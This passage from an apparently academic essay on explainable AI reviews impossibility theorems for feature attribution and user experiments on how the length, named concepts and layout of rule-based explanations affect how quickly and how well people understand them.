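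The reply succeeds against the literal wording, since a formula can contain a variable and still be universal. But it doesn't give designers a verdict on a model that holds for every user, which they might have hoped for. Barbiero and colleagues concede much of this. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes its own definition as "not universal", and *The Standard Interpretable Model* compares changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry.

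A shared formula would still be useful. Like the form in *In Terms of Explainability*, it requires anyone who claims interpretability to name the user, but it also requires them to state the translation. Barbiero and colleagues also sensibly separate questions for user studies, such as which premises suit a group of users, from questions that a formal check can settle once the premises are fixed. But the value of a formal check depends on how accurately the user is described, and their experiments measured models, not whether people could predict or correct those models.

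Another option is to leave the user out altogether. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that faithfulness is well-defined. Their argument depends on the hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If they are right, a shared standard could cover whether an explanation is true of the model, but judging whether anyone understands it would require a separate standard.

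### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Other mathematicians have looked for limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a common use of attributions, working out what would happen if an input changed. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases, as the bank's did.
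- **Linearity:** if the model just adds together a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem holds when the baseline includes some cases outside the range of changes the user is asking about and the model comes from a rich enough family. Roughly, such a family can combine any behaviour the user suspects near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

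Now suppose the user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the customer's score. For any rule that decides this from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss achieves 50% on both. A rule that guarantees 90% on one can guarantee at most 10% on the other, so it is no better than random guessing.

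To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues hold the model's behaviour near the customer fixed and alter it further away until the attribution reaches any number they like. A one-input example shows how. The customer earns £30,000, and the baseline is a single applicant earning £60,000:

| Model | Score at £25,000 | Score at £30,000 | Score at £35,000 | Score at £60,000 | Attribution to income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
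| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

When income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's score at £30,000 minus its score at £60,000. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, even though a raise to £35,000 helps the customer under A and hurts them under B. The raise has the same effect under A and C, but their attributions have opposite signs. Linearity extends the example to models with more inputs, because if the other inputs have no effect, income must get the same attribution as in the one-input model.

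Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. The researchers concluded from near-zero values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' results. That conclusion may have been correct, but the values alone couldn't guarantee it.

Attributions can also fail on models trained on real data, not just on models like B that were built to cause the failure. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether changing the input would affect the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only nearby inputs sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat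 guessing on images.

For our customer, the remedy is to enter £45,000 and run the model again. Repeated runs can also answer broader questions. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, provided that its output can't jump abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when many inputs may change together. The design principle is to decide exactly which question the explanation has to answer and then, where possible, answer it directly by running the model.

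### Why no attribution method is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reached a related result by showing that eight popular attribution methods all do the same job. Each replaces the model f, near a case x₀, with the simple function that makes the smallest average error:

g* = arg min over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

G is the set of simple functions allowed, which are linear for these methods. ξ is a random change to the case, and ℓ measures the error. The methods differ only in which changes they use and how they measure error. For instance, occlusion blanks out inputs one at a time, while SmoothGrad adds random noise to all of them.

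Their theorem uses a number d, the smallest worst-case error that any of the simple functions in G can achieve across all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of the case, its error reaches at least d in another. This follows from the definition of d, because every function in G has an error of at least d at some input, and one can draw a neighbourhood of the case that includes that input.

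Suppose a straight line is used to explain a model that squares its only input, which can be anything from 0 to 2. The best line overall is 2x − 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5, so d = 0.5. Near x = 1, the line 2x − 1 is much better. At x = 1.1, it gives 1.20, and the model gives 1.21. But at x = 2, it gives 3 instead of 4, an error of 1.

The theorem rules nothing out when the model is simple enough to belong to G, because d is then zero. Han and colleagues use this exception as a test for choosing methods, requiring an explanation to recover any model that is as simple as itself. Some well-known methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, fail this test on continuous data. If a model computes 2x and x is 3, they return the weight times the input, 6, while SmoothGrad returns the weight, 2.

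They also compared the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. For 100 cases, they altered the inputs that each method had ranked least important and measured how little the prediction changed. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the inputs were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when random noise was added. These results rule out a general rule such as "use SHAP", but users could still match the method to the kind of change they care about. Whoever designs a test of explanations therefore partly decides which method scores best.

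### Knowing more about the model, and ranking its inputs

Both theorems lose their force when the user already knows that the model is simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) builds its analysis around a user who knows that the model belongs to some family of functions, receives an explanation and then asks how many of those functions it rules out. With weak assumptions about the family, common post-hoc explanations are uninformative. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple, or robust to small changes. The paper conjectures that useful local explanations exist for every case only if the model is already simple. This would be a problem for post-hoc explanation, because people mostly want it for complicated models.

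Banks may also present attributions as a ranking, with the most important reason first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. A computer has checked the four-line proof. Its only assumption is the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can differ in which input matters more.

Suppose the bank trains its network twice on the same records, and income and postcode carry nearly the same information. One version relies mostly on income and the other mostly on postcode. A faithful ranking has to put each version's main input first, so the order changes between versions. A stable ranking has to keep the same order, and a complete ranking has to place one input above the other. The bank can keep any two of these properties but not all three. Giving up completeness by declaring a tie is probably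 the most honest choice.

### Which explanations the theorems bind

If the bank's model is a neural network, the results apply to its possible explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Attribution theorem | No-best-method theorem | Ranking theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores | Applies | Applies | Applies if the bank ranks them |
| Three rules that imitate the network | Doesn't apply | Same argument applies | Doesn't apply |
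| "You would have got the loan at £45,000" | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Han and colleagues state their theorem for local explanations, but the argument applies to any simple model that approximates a more complicated one. It is consistent with Rudin's point that an imitation must be wrong somewhere. The argument doesn't apply to the counterfactual, because the counterfactual reports what the model does with one altered application and doesn't approximate anything. It also wouldn't apply to the three rules if the bank replaced the network with them, because the rules would then be the model.

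The only limit here that applies to every explanation is much weaker. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so different models can share the same explanation. This matters only if the user asked about the missing part. Bilodeau and colleagues make the same distinction. They consider it obvious that two models can share an attribution, and their contribution was to show that the two can differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test.

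These theorems concern how much information an explanation carries about a model. They would hold even for a reader with unlimited patience, so they neither support nor undermine rules about length, wording or layout. Such rules depend on h, the reasoning of an actual user. The formal definitions take h as given, and determining it requires experiments with people.

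## An experiment that varied the complexity of rules

Lage and colleagues gave people decision sets, made the sets more complicated in one way at a time, and measured how long people took to answer questions about them. They suggested common design principles based on the slowdowns they found. The slowdowns are convincing, but the two domains the researchers tested were more alike than their topics suggest.

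### Dinner and medicine for aliens

Someone who knows about medicine could answer questions about a medical model from experience and ignore the explanation. To prevent this, Lage and colleagues made the questions about fictional aliens. In the recipe experiments, a machine learning system had supposedly learned what each alien liked to eat in different settings. In the medical experiments, it had supposedly learned which drugs would treat each alien's symptoms. Every question involved a new alien, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods were grains or which drugs were antibiotics.

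The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand, imitating the kind that algorithms learn. One of their examples, lightly reworded, has two lines:

- If calm, or nodding and sunny: spices, or vegetables and grains.
- If rainy and grumpy, or calm: dairy or vegetables.

Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. The first line applies, because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because it isn't rainy and the alien isn't calm. Participants answered three types of question:

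- **Simulation:** What should the alien eat? Spices would do, and so would vegetables with grains.
- **Verification:** Would carrots and rice satisfy the alien? Yes, because carrots are vegetables and rice is a grain.
- **Counterfactual:** Would that change if it were rainy instead of sunny? Now only the second line applies. It accepts vegetables, so the alien is still satisfied and the answer is no.

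Each experiment varied one kind of complexity. The size experiment used decision sets with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each output. In the repeated-terms experiment, the relevant conditions appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

The remaining experiments varied the number of cognitive chunks. A chunk here is a combination of conditions that may recur in the decision set, and the reader has to work it out on the way to the answer. There were 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either with names or without. In an example from the 2018 precursor by Narayanan and colleagues, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". With the name, the reader needs two lines:

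- If coughing or checking the news: windy.
- If weekend and windy: fruit and grains.

Without it, one longer line is enough:

- If weekend, and either coughing or checking the news: fruit and grains.

The term "chunk" goes back to the psychologist George Miller, whose 1956 paper on short-term memory gave the old estimate of about seven items. An item can be complex if the person already knows it. CIAFBINSA is nine letters, but only three chunks to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Seven may be too high, and Nielsen, in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, tells designers to plan for four. Neither number sets a limit on written explanations, since readers can look back at the page. Lage and colleagues tested no more than five chunks and fitted a straight line to the times, so they could not have detected a sudden limit at seven.

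The researchers recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the study, reports that participants earned $3 and took 19 minutes on average. Participants had two chances to get a set of three practice questions right. The researchers excluded anyone who failed both times, as well as six people who had spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900 participants.

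### What an extra line or concept costs

The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers:

| Change to the decision set | Recipes | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more chunk | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Leaving the chunks unnamed | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

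In medicine, going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds (8 × 1.17), while going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds (4 × 6.04). The effects of repetition were not statistically significant in either domain, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

If these figures carried over to the bank, a reader would take seven or eight seconds longer with a decision set of ten lines than with the current three. Thirty lines would take about half a minute longer than three, assuming the trend continues well beyond the longest set in the experiment. A loan officer could probably accept that delay. Five new concepts would add about as much time as the 27 extra lines.

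Lage and colleagues write that size had a significant effect on response time only in the recipe domain, but their p-values show a significant effect only in the medical domain. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. They made the usual threshold of 0.05 stricter to allow for the number of tests. Eleven factors, three measures and two domains make 66 tests, so a p-value had to be below about 0.0008. The p-values for the number of lines were 0.00001 in medicine and 0.003 in recipes, and those for output terms were 0.00007 and 0.04.

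The column headings are almost certainly right, because an earlier workshop paper by Lage and colleagues covered only the recipe experiments and has the same figures as the later paper's recipe column. The text swaps the domains in three other places. This hardly affects the main conclusion, since an extra line had nearly the same effect in both domains. But a reader who relied on the text might conclude that length matters only when the stakes are low, which is the opposite of what the significance tests found.

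Participants also rated each question from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings mostly followed the response times, with each chunk adding about 0.2 points and each line 0.05. Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies might save money by asking people for ratings. But they warn that the ratings could have followed the times because participants were paid a flat $3, which gave them a reason to dislike slow questions.

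### Accuracy hardly changed

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people spent more time on hard questions instead of getting them wrong. In their pilot studies, time limits greatly reduced accuracy because people guessed as time ran out. They expect that under time pressure the effects on speed would become effects on accuracy. This is plausible, but the main experiments did not test it.

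Some later papers describe the result differently. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites the study as finding that repeated terms and rule size can influence accuracy, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites it as finding that longer explanations sometimes stopped users from drawing appropriate conclusions. The precursor would have been a slightly better source, because Narayanan and colleagues found that longer decision sets significantly lowered accuracy in medicine. However, they also found that extra chunks raised accuracy in that domain, and they suggest that some kinds of complexity may push people into slower, more careful thinking.

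The type of question did affect accuracy. People got more counterfactual questions wrong than simulation questions, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, depending on the experiment. A refused applicant who has only the bank's rules faces a counterfactual question when working out whether a higher income would have changed the decision. The results are a reason to give applicants the answer as a counterfactual explanation, although nobody in these experiments received one.

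### Why named concepts were slower

People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the chunks had no names and the conditions were written out in full, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. The precursor found a similar difference of 12 to 15 seconds.

Names slow readers partly because each one needs a line to define it. The decision sets had three chunks on average, so naming them added three lines. At just over a second per line, that explains three or four of the extra seconds. The reader also has to find the definition, remember the result and find the line that uses it. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may have made the decision set harder to scan, or that people would rather work out the answer from one long line than from two short ones.

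I suspect that the names were also a problem. "CIA" saves effort because the reader already knows what it stands for. "Windy" would mislead anyone who relied on its ordinary meaning, because here it describes an alien that is coughing or checking the news. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) discusses an earlier experiment in which people answered questions about a family tree using definitions such as "grandfather". It concludes that intermediate concepts can make a set of rules easier to understand only if they mean something to the user. Algorithms that invent concepts don't usually give them meaningful names, so *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) tries having language models suggest names.

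The design also gave participants little chance to benefit from learning the names. Each named chunk appeared only twice after its definition, and the next question introduced a new alien with new rules. Nielsen describes some mental effort as an investment, because learning how a product works helps on every later visit. A loan officer who uses the same rules every day might learn once what the bank means by "stretched borrower" and save time for years. *Incremental XAI* (2024) makes the related criticism that methods which simplify one explanation at a time neglect people's ability to accumulate knowledge.

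So the experiments support a fairly specific rule, that an explanation shouldn't define a new term for a reader who will use it only once or twice. They don't show that named concepts are bad for regular users. Lage and colleagues call for experiments with more familiar concepts and more frequent use.

### The ranking is less stable than the directions

Lage and colleagues rank the kinds of complexity by their effect on response time, with chunks first, then size, then repetition. The precursor is a good test of this ranking. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and kept 452, using the same two domains but only the verification task. Here is the estimated cost, in seconds, of going from the lowest to the highest level in each study:

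| Change | 2018 recipes | 2018 medicine | 2019 recipes | 2019 medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2 to 10 lines | 30 | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| From 1 to 5 chunks | 34 | 18 | 24 | 24 |

Extra lines and extra chunks both slowed people down every time. But in 2018 the extra lines added about as much time as the extra chunks, and in medicine they added more. A single line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, around three times as much as in 2019. The 2019 study used different decision sets and averaged over three tasks, and it isn't clear which of these differences made the delay per line so much shorter.

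The effect of repetition is also less certain than it looks. In the 2018 study, each repetition added 2.4 seconds in the recipe domain, which was statistically significant, and 2.1 seconds in medicine, which was not. Based on the 2019 p-values, the true effect in that study could have been anything from slightly below zero to about 3 seconds for recipes and 5 seconds for medicine. Both 2018 figures fall within those ranges. It is therefore fair to summarize the two studies as finding that repetition has a small effect, but not that it has no effect.

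Comparing chunks with lines is also a problem. In the chunk experiments, participants had to work through every chunk to reach the answer, because the researchers wanted to prevent skimming. In the size experiments, they could skip any line that didn't apply. The ranking may therefore depend less on concepts than on whether people must process the text or can ignore it. If so, a long decision set would be easy to use as long as readers could quickly find the right line.

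Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, found that layout makes a large difference to how long people take to answer questions about rules. They gave 338 people the same 18 rules about the risk of an invented disease. One group saw the rules as ordinary text, while the others saw them in a grid with a column for each feature, so that every condition on calcium, for example, was in the same place. The grid cut the average time on one type of question by about 19 seconds, from just over 40 seconds, and on another by 7 to 11 seconds. Accuracy was about the same with every layout. The time added by an extra line therefore depends partly on how the lines are set out, and a designer may gain more from improving the layout than from deleting rules.

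### What to penalise when training a readable model

The practical aim of the experiments was to help developers train models that people can follow. With penalties like those in the insurance example, an algorithm that learns decision sets might minimise

average error + λ₁ × lines + λ₂ × output terms + λ₃ × chunks + λ₄ × repetitions

where each λ is the weight of a penalty. Every penalty can make the model less accurate, so it makes sense to penalise only what actually burdens readers. Lage and colleagues recommend concentrating on chunks and length. They point out that researchers had instead put effort into keeping the rules in a decision set distinct from one another, which they treat as equivalent to limiting repetition.

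Until someone explains why the 2018 and 2019 response times imply such different weights, developers can use the experiments to decide what to penalise but not how much. If they took the weights directly from the 2019 times, λ₃ would be five or six times λ₁, so a new concept would have to save at least five lines to be worth including. With the 2018 times, saving one or two lines would be enough.

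The advice about repetition also needs a qualification, because rules can repeat a condition without overlapping. "Refuse if income is low and debts are high" and "approve if income is low and debts are low" both mention low income, but no applicant falls under both. Overlapping rules can give the same applicant two different answers, which is a problem however quickly people can read them, so the experiments are not a reason to stop penalising overlap.

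Not all later methods have followed the recommendations. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) still treats a small overlap between rules as essential to interpretability, which is defensible for the reason above. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) measures complexity by the total number of conditions in all the rules, and states that this "directly reflects the cognitive effort" of inspecting the model. That may be roughly true for someone who has to read every rule, but someone checking a single case should need much less effort for a condition in a line they can skip than for one they have to work through.

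### From two domains to general principles

The main evidence for common principles is that effects had the same direction in both domains. Lage and colleagues counted 21 cases in which a factor had a significant effect in at least one domain. In 19 of them, the 95% confidence intervals for the two domains were on the same side of zero. In each of the other two, one domain's interval included zero, so no effect clearly reversed.

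However, 13 of the 21 effects come from the type of question, such as counterfactual questions taking longer. Only eight concern the explanation itself, namely the effects of lines, output terms, chunks and naming on response time and on perceived difficulty. All eight agreed across the domains, but the times and ratings came from the same people answering the same questions, so the evidence for design principles covers only four factors.

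Lage and colleagues also wrote one decision set for each combination of settings, such as five lines with two output terms, and used the same logical structure for recipes and medicine, changing only the words. If the ten-line sets were awkward for reasons unrelated to their length, they would have been awkward in both domains. The agreement between domains is therefore good evidence that vocabulary and imagined stakes make little difference, but much weaker evidence that the effects would hold for a different set of rules. The precursor adds some support because its effects went in the same directions. The experiment didn't test real stakes, since a mistake about an alien's medicine harmed nobody.

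Lage and colleagues also report that the trends were consistent across tasks, but they based this on plotted averages and didn't test it formally. In their regressions, they let overall speed vary by task but assumed that an extra chunk had the same effect in every task. Some consistency was likely anyway, because all three tasks depend on simulating the model. To verify a recommendation, people work through the rules and compare the result with the recommendation. To answer a counterfactual question, they may have to work through the rules twice. The trends could differ for tasks that need knowledge from outside the explanation, and whether easier simulation leads to better decisions is a separate question.

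Another limit is that Lage and colleagues designed the tasks with expert users in mind but tested lay people, most of them from the US or Canada. They then excluded more than half for failing the practice questions. Many of those people were probably rushing to collect the fee, but others may have found the rules too hard. Some applicants refused by a bank will also find such rules too hard, and the experiments don't show what would help them.

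Lage and colleagues left open whether there are "universals that make for interpretable procedures" across decision sets, decision trees and other forms, or whether each scenario has "its own set of requirements". They also asked whether any universals would carry over to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but two later studies are relevant to these questions. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) applied chunk counting to models that predict house prices. These models show the effect of each feature as a line chart, and the researchers counted a new chunk wherever a curve changed direction. They timed 305 people as they studied and memorised different sets of charts. More charts and more complicated curves took longer to read, so the general trend also held for regression.

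Abdul and colleagues found that a chart with a single straight line added 1.83 times as much to their measure of reading time as one piece of a curve. They think that people process several pieces of a curve together. This fits George Miller's original point that a chunk is whatever the reader can treat as one unit, but it means that designers can't count chunks the same way for every form of explanation. Designers first have to measure how much each form adds to reading time, as Abdul and colleagues did before using the count to choose among models.

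In *Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026), 73 participants compared a computer's solutions for packing items into bins. In each trial, they saw two equally good solutions to the same problem and chose the one that was easier to understand. They preferred solutions that were close to a simple strategy (fill the largest bin first, starting with the largest items), had simple contents in each bin, and had everything displayed in order of size. A typical difference between the two solutions in any one of these properties lowered the odds of choosing the more complex one by 21% to 31%.

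Preferences and times did not match as well here as they had for Lage and colleagues. Only the first property was linked to faster choices, although an exploratory study with the same number of people had linked all three. This doesn't directly contradict Lage and colleagues, because the times measured how long people took to choose a solution, not to use one. It is still a reason not to substitute ratings for timed tasks. Together, the three properties explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices.

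Pegler and colleagues suggest using such properties as penalties or tie-breakers. Breaking ties avoids the usual loss of accuracy, because the computer picks the most readable of several equally good solutions. A bank could do the same if training produced several decision sets with the same error rate.

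## Other experiments on length, detail and simplicity

Brevity is the most likely candidate for a universal design principle, but experiments disagree about it, and much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Extra lines slowed readers down in both domains that Lage and colleagues tested. In other experiments, people preferred the longer explanation or made worse judgments about a case after seeing a very short one. People can answer quickly from an explanation they dislike, or like an explanation that leaves them with a wrong idea of the model.

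### Speed and accuracy

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several formats for presenting a model. The participants, business students who had never used any of the formats, classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and confidence. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) summarises these results as favouring decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

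Such a table can be longer than the equivalent rules. The bank's decision set has three rules, but it depends on three yes-or-no conditions (low income, high debts, a missed payment), so a full table would have eight rows. Merging rows that give the same answer would shrink it, but the table's main advantage is probably that readers can go straight to the relevant row. However, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* cites the study as linking larger models to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the link was less clear in some parts of the experiment.

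Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked for opinions instead of testing performance. They showed students (50 of them, according to Piltaver and colleagues) pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms, and asked which in each pair was easier to understand. Students found trees easier to understand than rules. Larger models tended to get lower ratings on at least one of the two datasets, but students sometimes judged a larger model more understandable than a smaller one. The models were fairly small and the subject was unfamiliar, so these results may be weak evidence about large models. A tiny tree can also look wrong because it leaves out something the reader expects to matter.

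Piltaver and colleagues then used a familiar subject, larger trees and timed questions. They collected answers to 98 questions from 69 people, some of them data-mining experts, about trees with between 3 and 11 leaves (the end points where the tree gives its answer). The most important influence on comprehensibility was "question depth", or how far down the tree the reader had to go to answer a given question, which mattered more than the number of leaves or the tree's overall depth.

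This matters a good deal for how designers measure length. Suppose the bank has two decision trees, each with eight leaves. In the first, every applicant passes through three questions. The second is a chain of seven questions, where half of the remaining applicants get their answer at each step. The average number of questions in the chain is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … ≈ 2

so a loan officer would usually get through it faster, even though it is more than twice as deep. The unlucky applicants at the bottom would have to follow all seven steps. Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure of this general type, a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. Counting lines or leaves would miss the difference between the two trees completely.

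### Leaving things out, and getting things wrong

Shortening an explanation of a complicated model means either saying less about the model or describing it as simpler than it is. The first reduces what *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls completeness (telling the whole truth), and the second reduces what it calls soundness (telling nothing but the truth). Soundness is close to faithfulness. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether attribution scores add up.

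If the bank's network uses income, debts, payment record and postcode, an explanation that accurately describes only the effect of income is sound but incomplete. An explanation that covers all four inputs but wrongly describes each as having a fixed effect is more complete but less sound.

Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness and completeness, then assessed their mental models, or how they thought the system worked. More complete explanations produced better mental models, and completeness mattered more than soundness. Participants also found the more complete explanations more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, they found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

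Only 17 people took part, spread over four versions, so the ranking of completeness above soundness is tentative. The result still counts against the advice to keep explanations short, because the cuts that save the most reading time may remove what people need to understand the system. It also suggests that a simplified explanation isn't necessarily easier to follow, because someone who keeps seeing recommendations that don't fit the explanation has to work out why.

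### Spotting a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments on this subject. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw how it weighted them or saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

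For ordinary apartments, people who could see the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, and people who could see the eight-input model were the worst, even compared with those who saw no workings. This suggests that a long explanation can be worse for simulatability than none. The researchers noticed the eight-input result only after the fact, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

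Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Those who saw the two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the hidden eight-input model, although nearly everyone would have been more accurate by copying their model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments that the model was bound to get wrong. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms got $700,000 for two bathrooms that few buyers would want. A reader who understood the model might be expected to notice. Instead, people who could see the workings stayed closer to the inflated price:

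| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people worse at correcting this error when they could see the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

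The researchers' explanation is that information overload kept people busy with the numbers, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this, because an earlier look at the apartment and an explicit warning would both draw attention to the rooms. But the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, and two numbers are not much information to take in. Seeing a price per bathroom may instead have made the high total look justified. The warning would have helped in that case too, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

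The number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people caught the errors, and in the fourth experiment the explanation was already about as short as it could be, so shortening it would not have solved the problem. Adding a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms did help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

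### What people like

Psychologists have mostly studied which explanations people prefer. Lombrozo (2007) asked people about the diseases of imaginary aliens. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants generally preferred explanations with fewer causes, but chose the more probable one when they knew the probabilities, even if it was more complex.

An explanation with fewer causes can easily be the less likely one. If one disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, and two unrelated diseases affect 1 in 20 each, an alien is more likely to have both of the common diseases (1/20 × 1/20 = 1 in 400) than the rare one. Preferring a single cause would then lead to the wrong diagnosis.

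*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar study by Read and Marcus-Newhall, about a woman who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. People preferred the explanation that she is pregnant to the explanation that she has stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus. In these studies, a "simple" explanation is one with few causes, and it can still be long.

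Johnson and colleagues, as Blom and colleagues describe their theory, think that people use simplicity and complexity as clues to different things. Bayes' rule says how probable an explanation H is, given the evidence E:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)

The first term on the right is how likely the explanation was before the evidence was seen, and people take simplicity as a sign that it was likely. The second is how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. People favour complexity when judging this term, because more causes have more chances to produce each part of what happened. They can therefore prefer either a simpler or a more complex explanation, depending on which term they are thinking about.

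Johnson and colleagues also found that people favoured simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. A credit model could be seen as either. A developer might think of it as a machine, while a customer might think of a refusal as something the bank did to them. If so, they might want explanations of different complexity for the same decision. These experiments didn't test explanations of models, though.

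Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that a satisfying explanation should be as complex as the event it explains. They described events with either one relevant detail or three, and varied the complexity of the explanation. Satisfaction rose with the explanation's complexity for both kinds of event, and rose faster for the complex events. This only partly supports their proposal. If people wanted a strict match, they should have been less satisfied with a complex explanation of a simple event, but they were more satisfied.

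Other studies also find that people like detail. Zemla and colleagues collected real explanations from Wikipedia, HowThingsWork.com and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. Longer explanations and those with more causes got higher ratings. But longer answers may have come from people who knew more, and the explainer's apparent expertise also raised ratings. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* gathered about 3,000 judgements of rules and found no strong preference for short ones, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

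Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people liked even details they considered irrelevant to the event. In Tetlock and Boettger's study, irrelevant facts about a student made people's predictions less extreme. Readers may therefore like details that hinder their judgment, which is a good reason to be careful with ratings.

### Which details people miss

Blom and colleagues come closest to testing these ideas on a real explanation system. Their system explains the conclusions of logical reasoning software, such as why a boat is probably fishing illegally or why there will be fog. It starts with the full chain of reasoning and can make three kinds of cut:

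- It can remove repeated facts and trivial logical steps.
- It can remove the rules that connect the evidence to the conclusion, such as the definition of illegal fishing.
- It can remove background knowledge, such as the location of a port.

The researchers recruited 123 people online and kept 111. Each person saw six pairs of explanations, each pair with a shorter and a longer one, and rated both on whether they were understandable, sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. In ten of the comparisons, the longer explanation got significantly higher ratings on all five questions. The threshold for significance was 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05.

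Restoring the repeated facts, however, made no significant difference, and 65% of people said the longer version contained nothing additional that helped. Restoring background knowledge to an explanation that still had its connecting rules made no significant difference either. One of the restored facts, in an explanation of a heatwave, was that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25. But when the connecting rules were missing, people complained that the explanation was disjointed. With fog, for example, they wanted to know why the listed conditions would cause it.

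So people objected to some cuts and not others, even though every fact in the full version had played a part in the software's reasoning. Blom and colleagues conclude that the type of information matters more than simplicity or complexity as such. Their evidence is people's opinions, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Still, the pattern fits the results on mental models, where more complete explanations helped.

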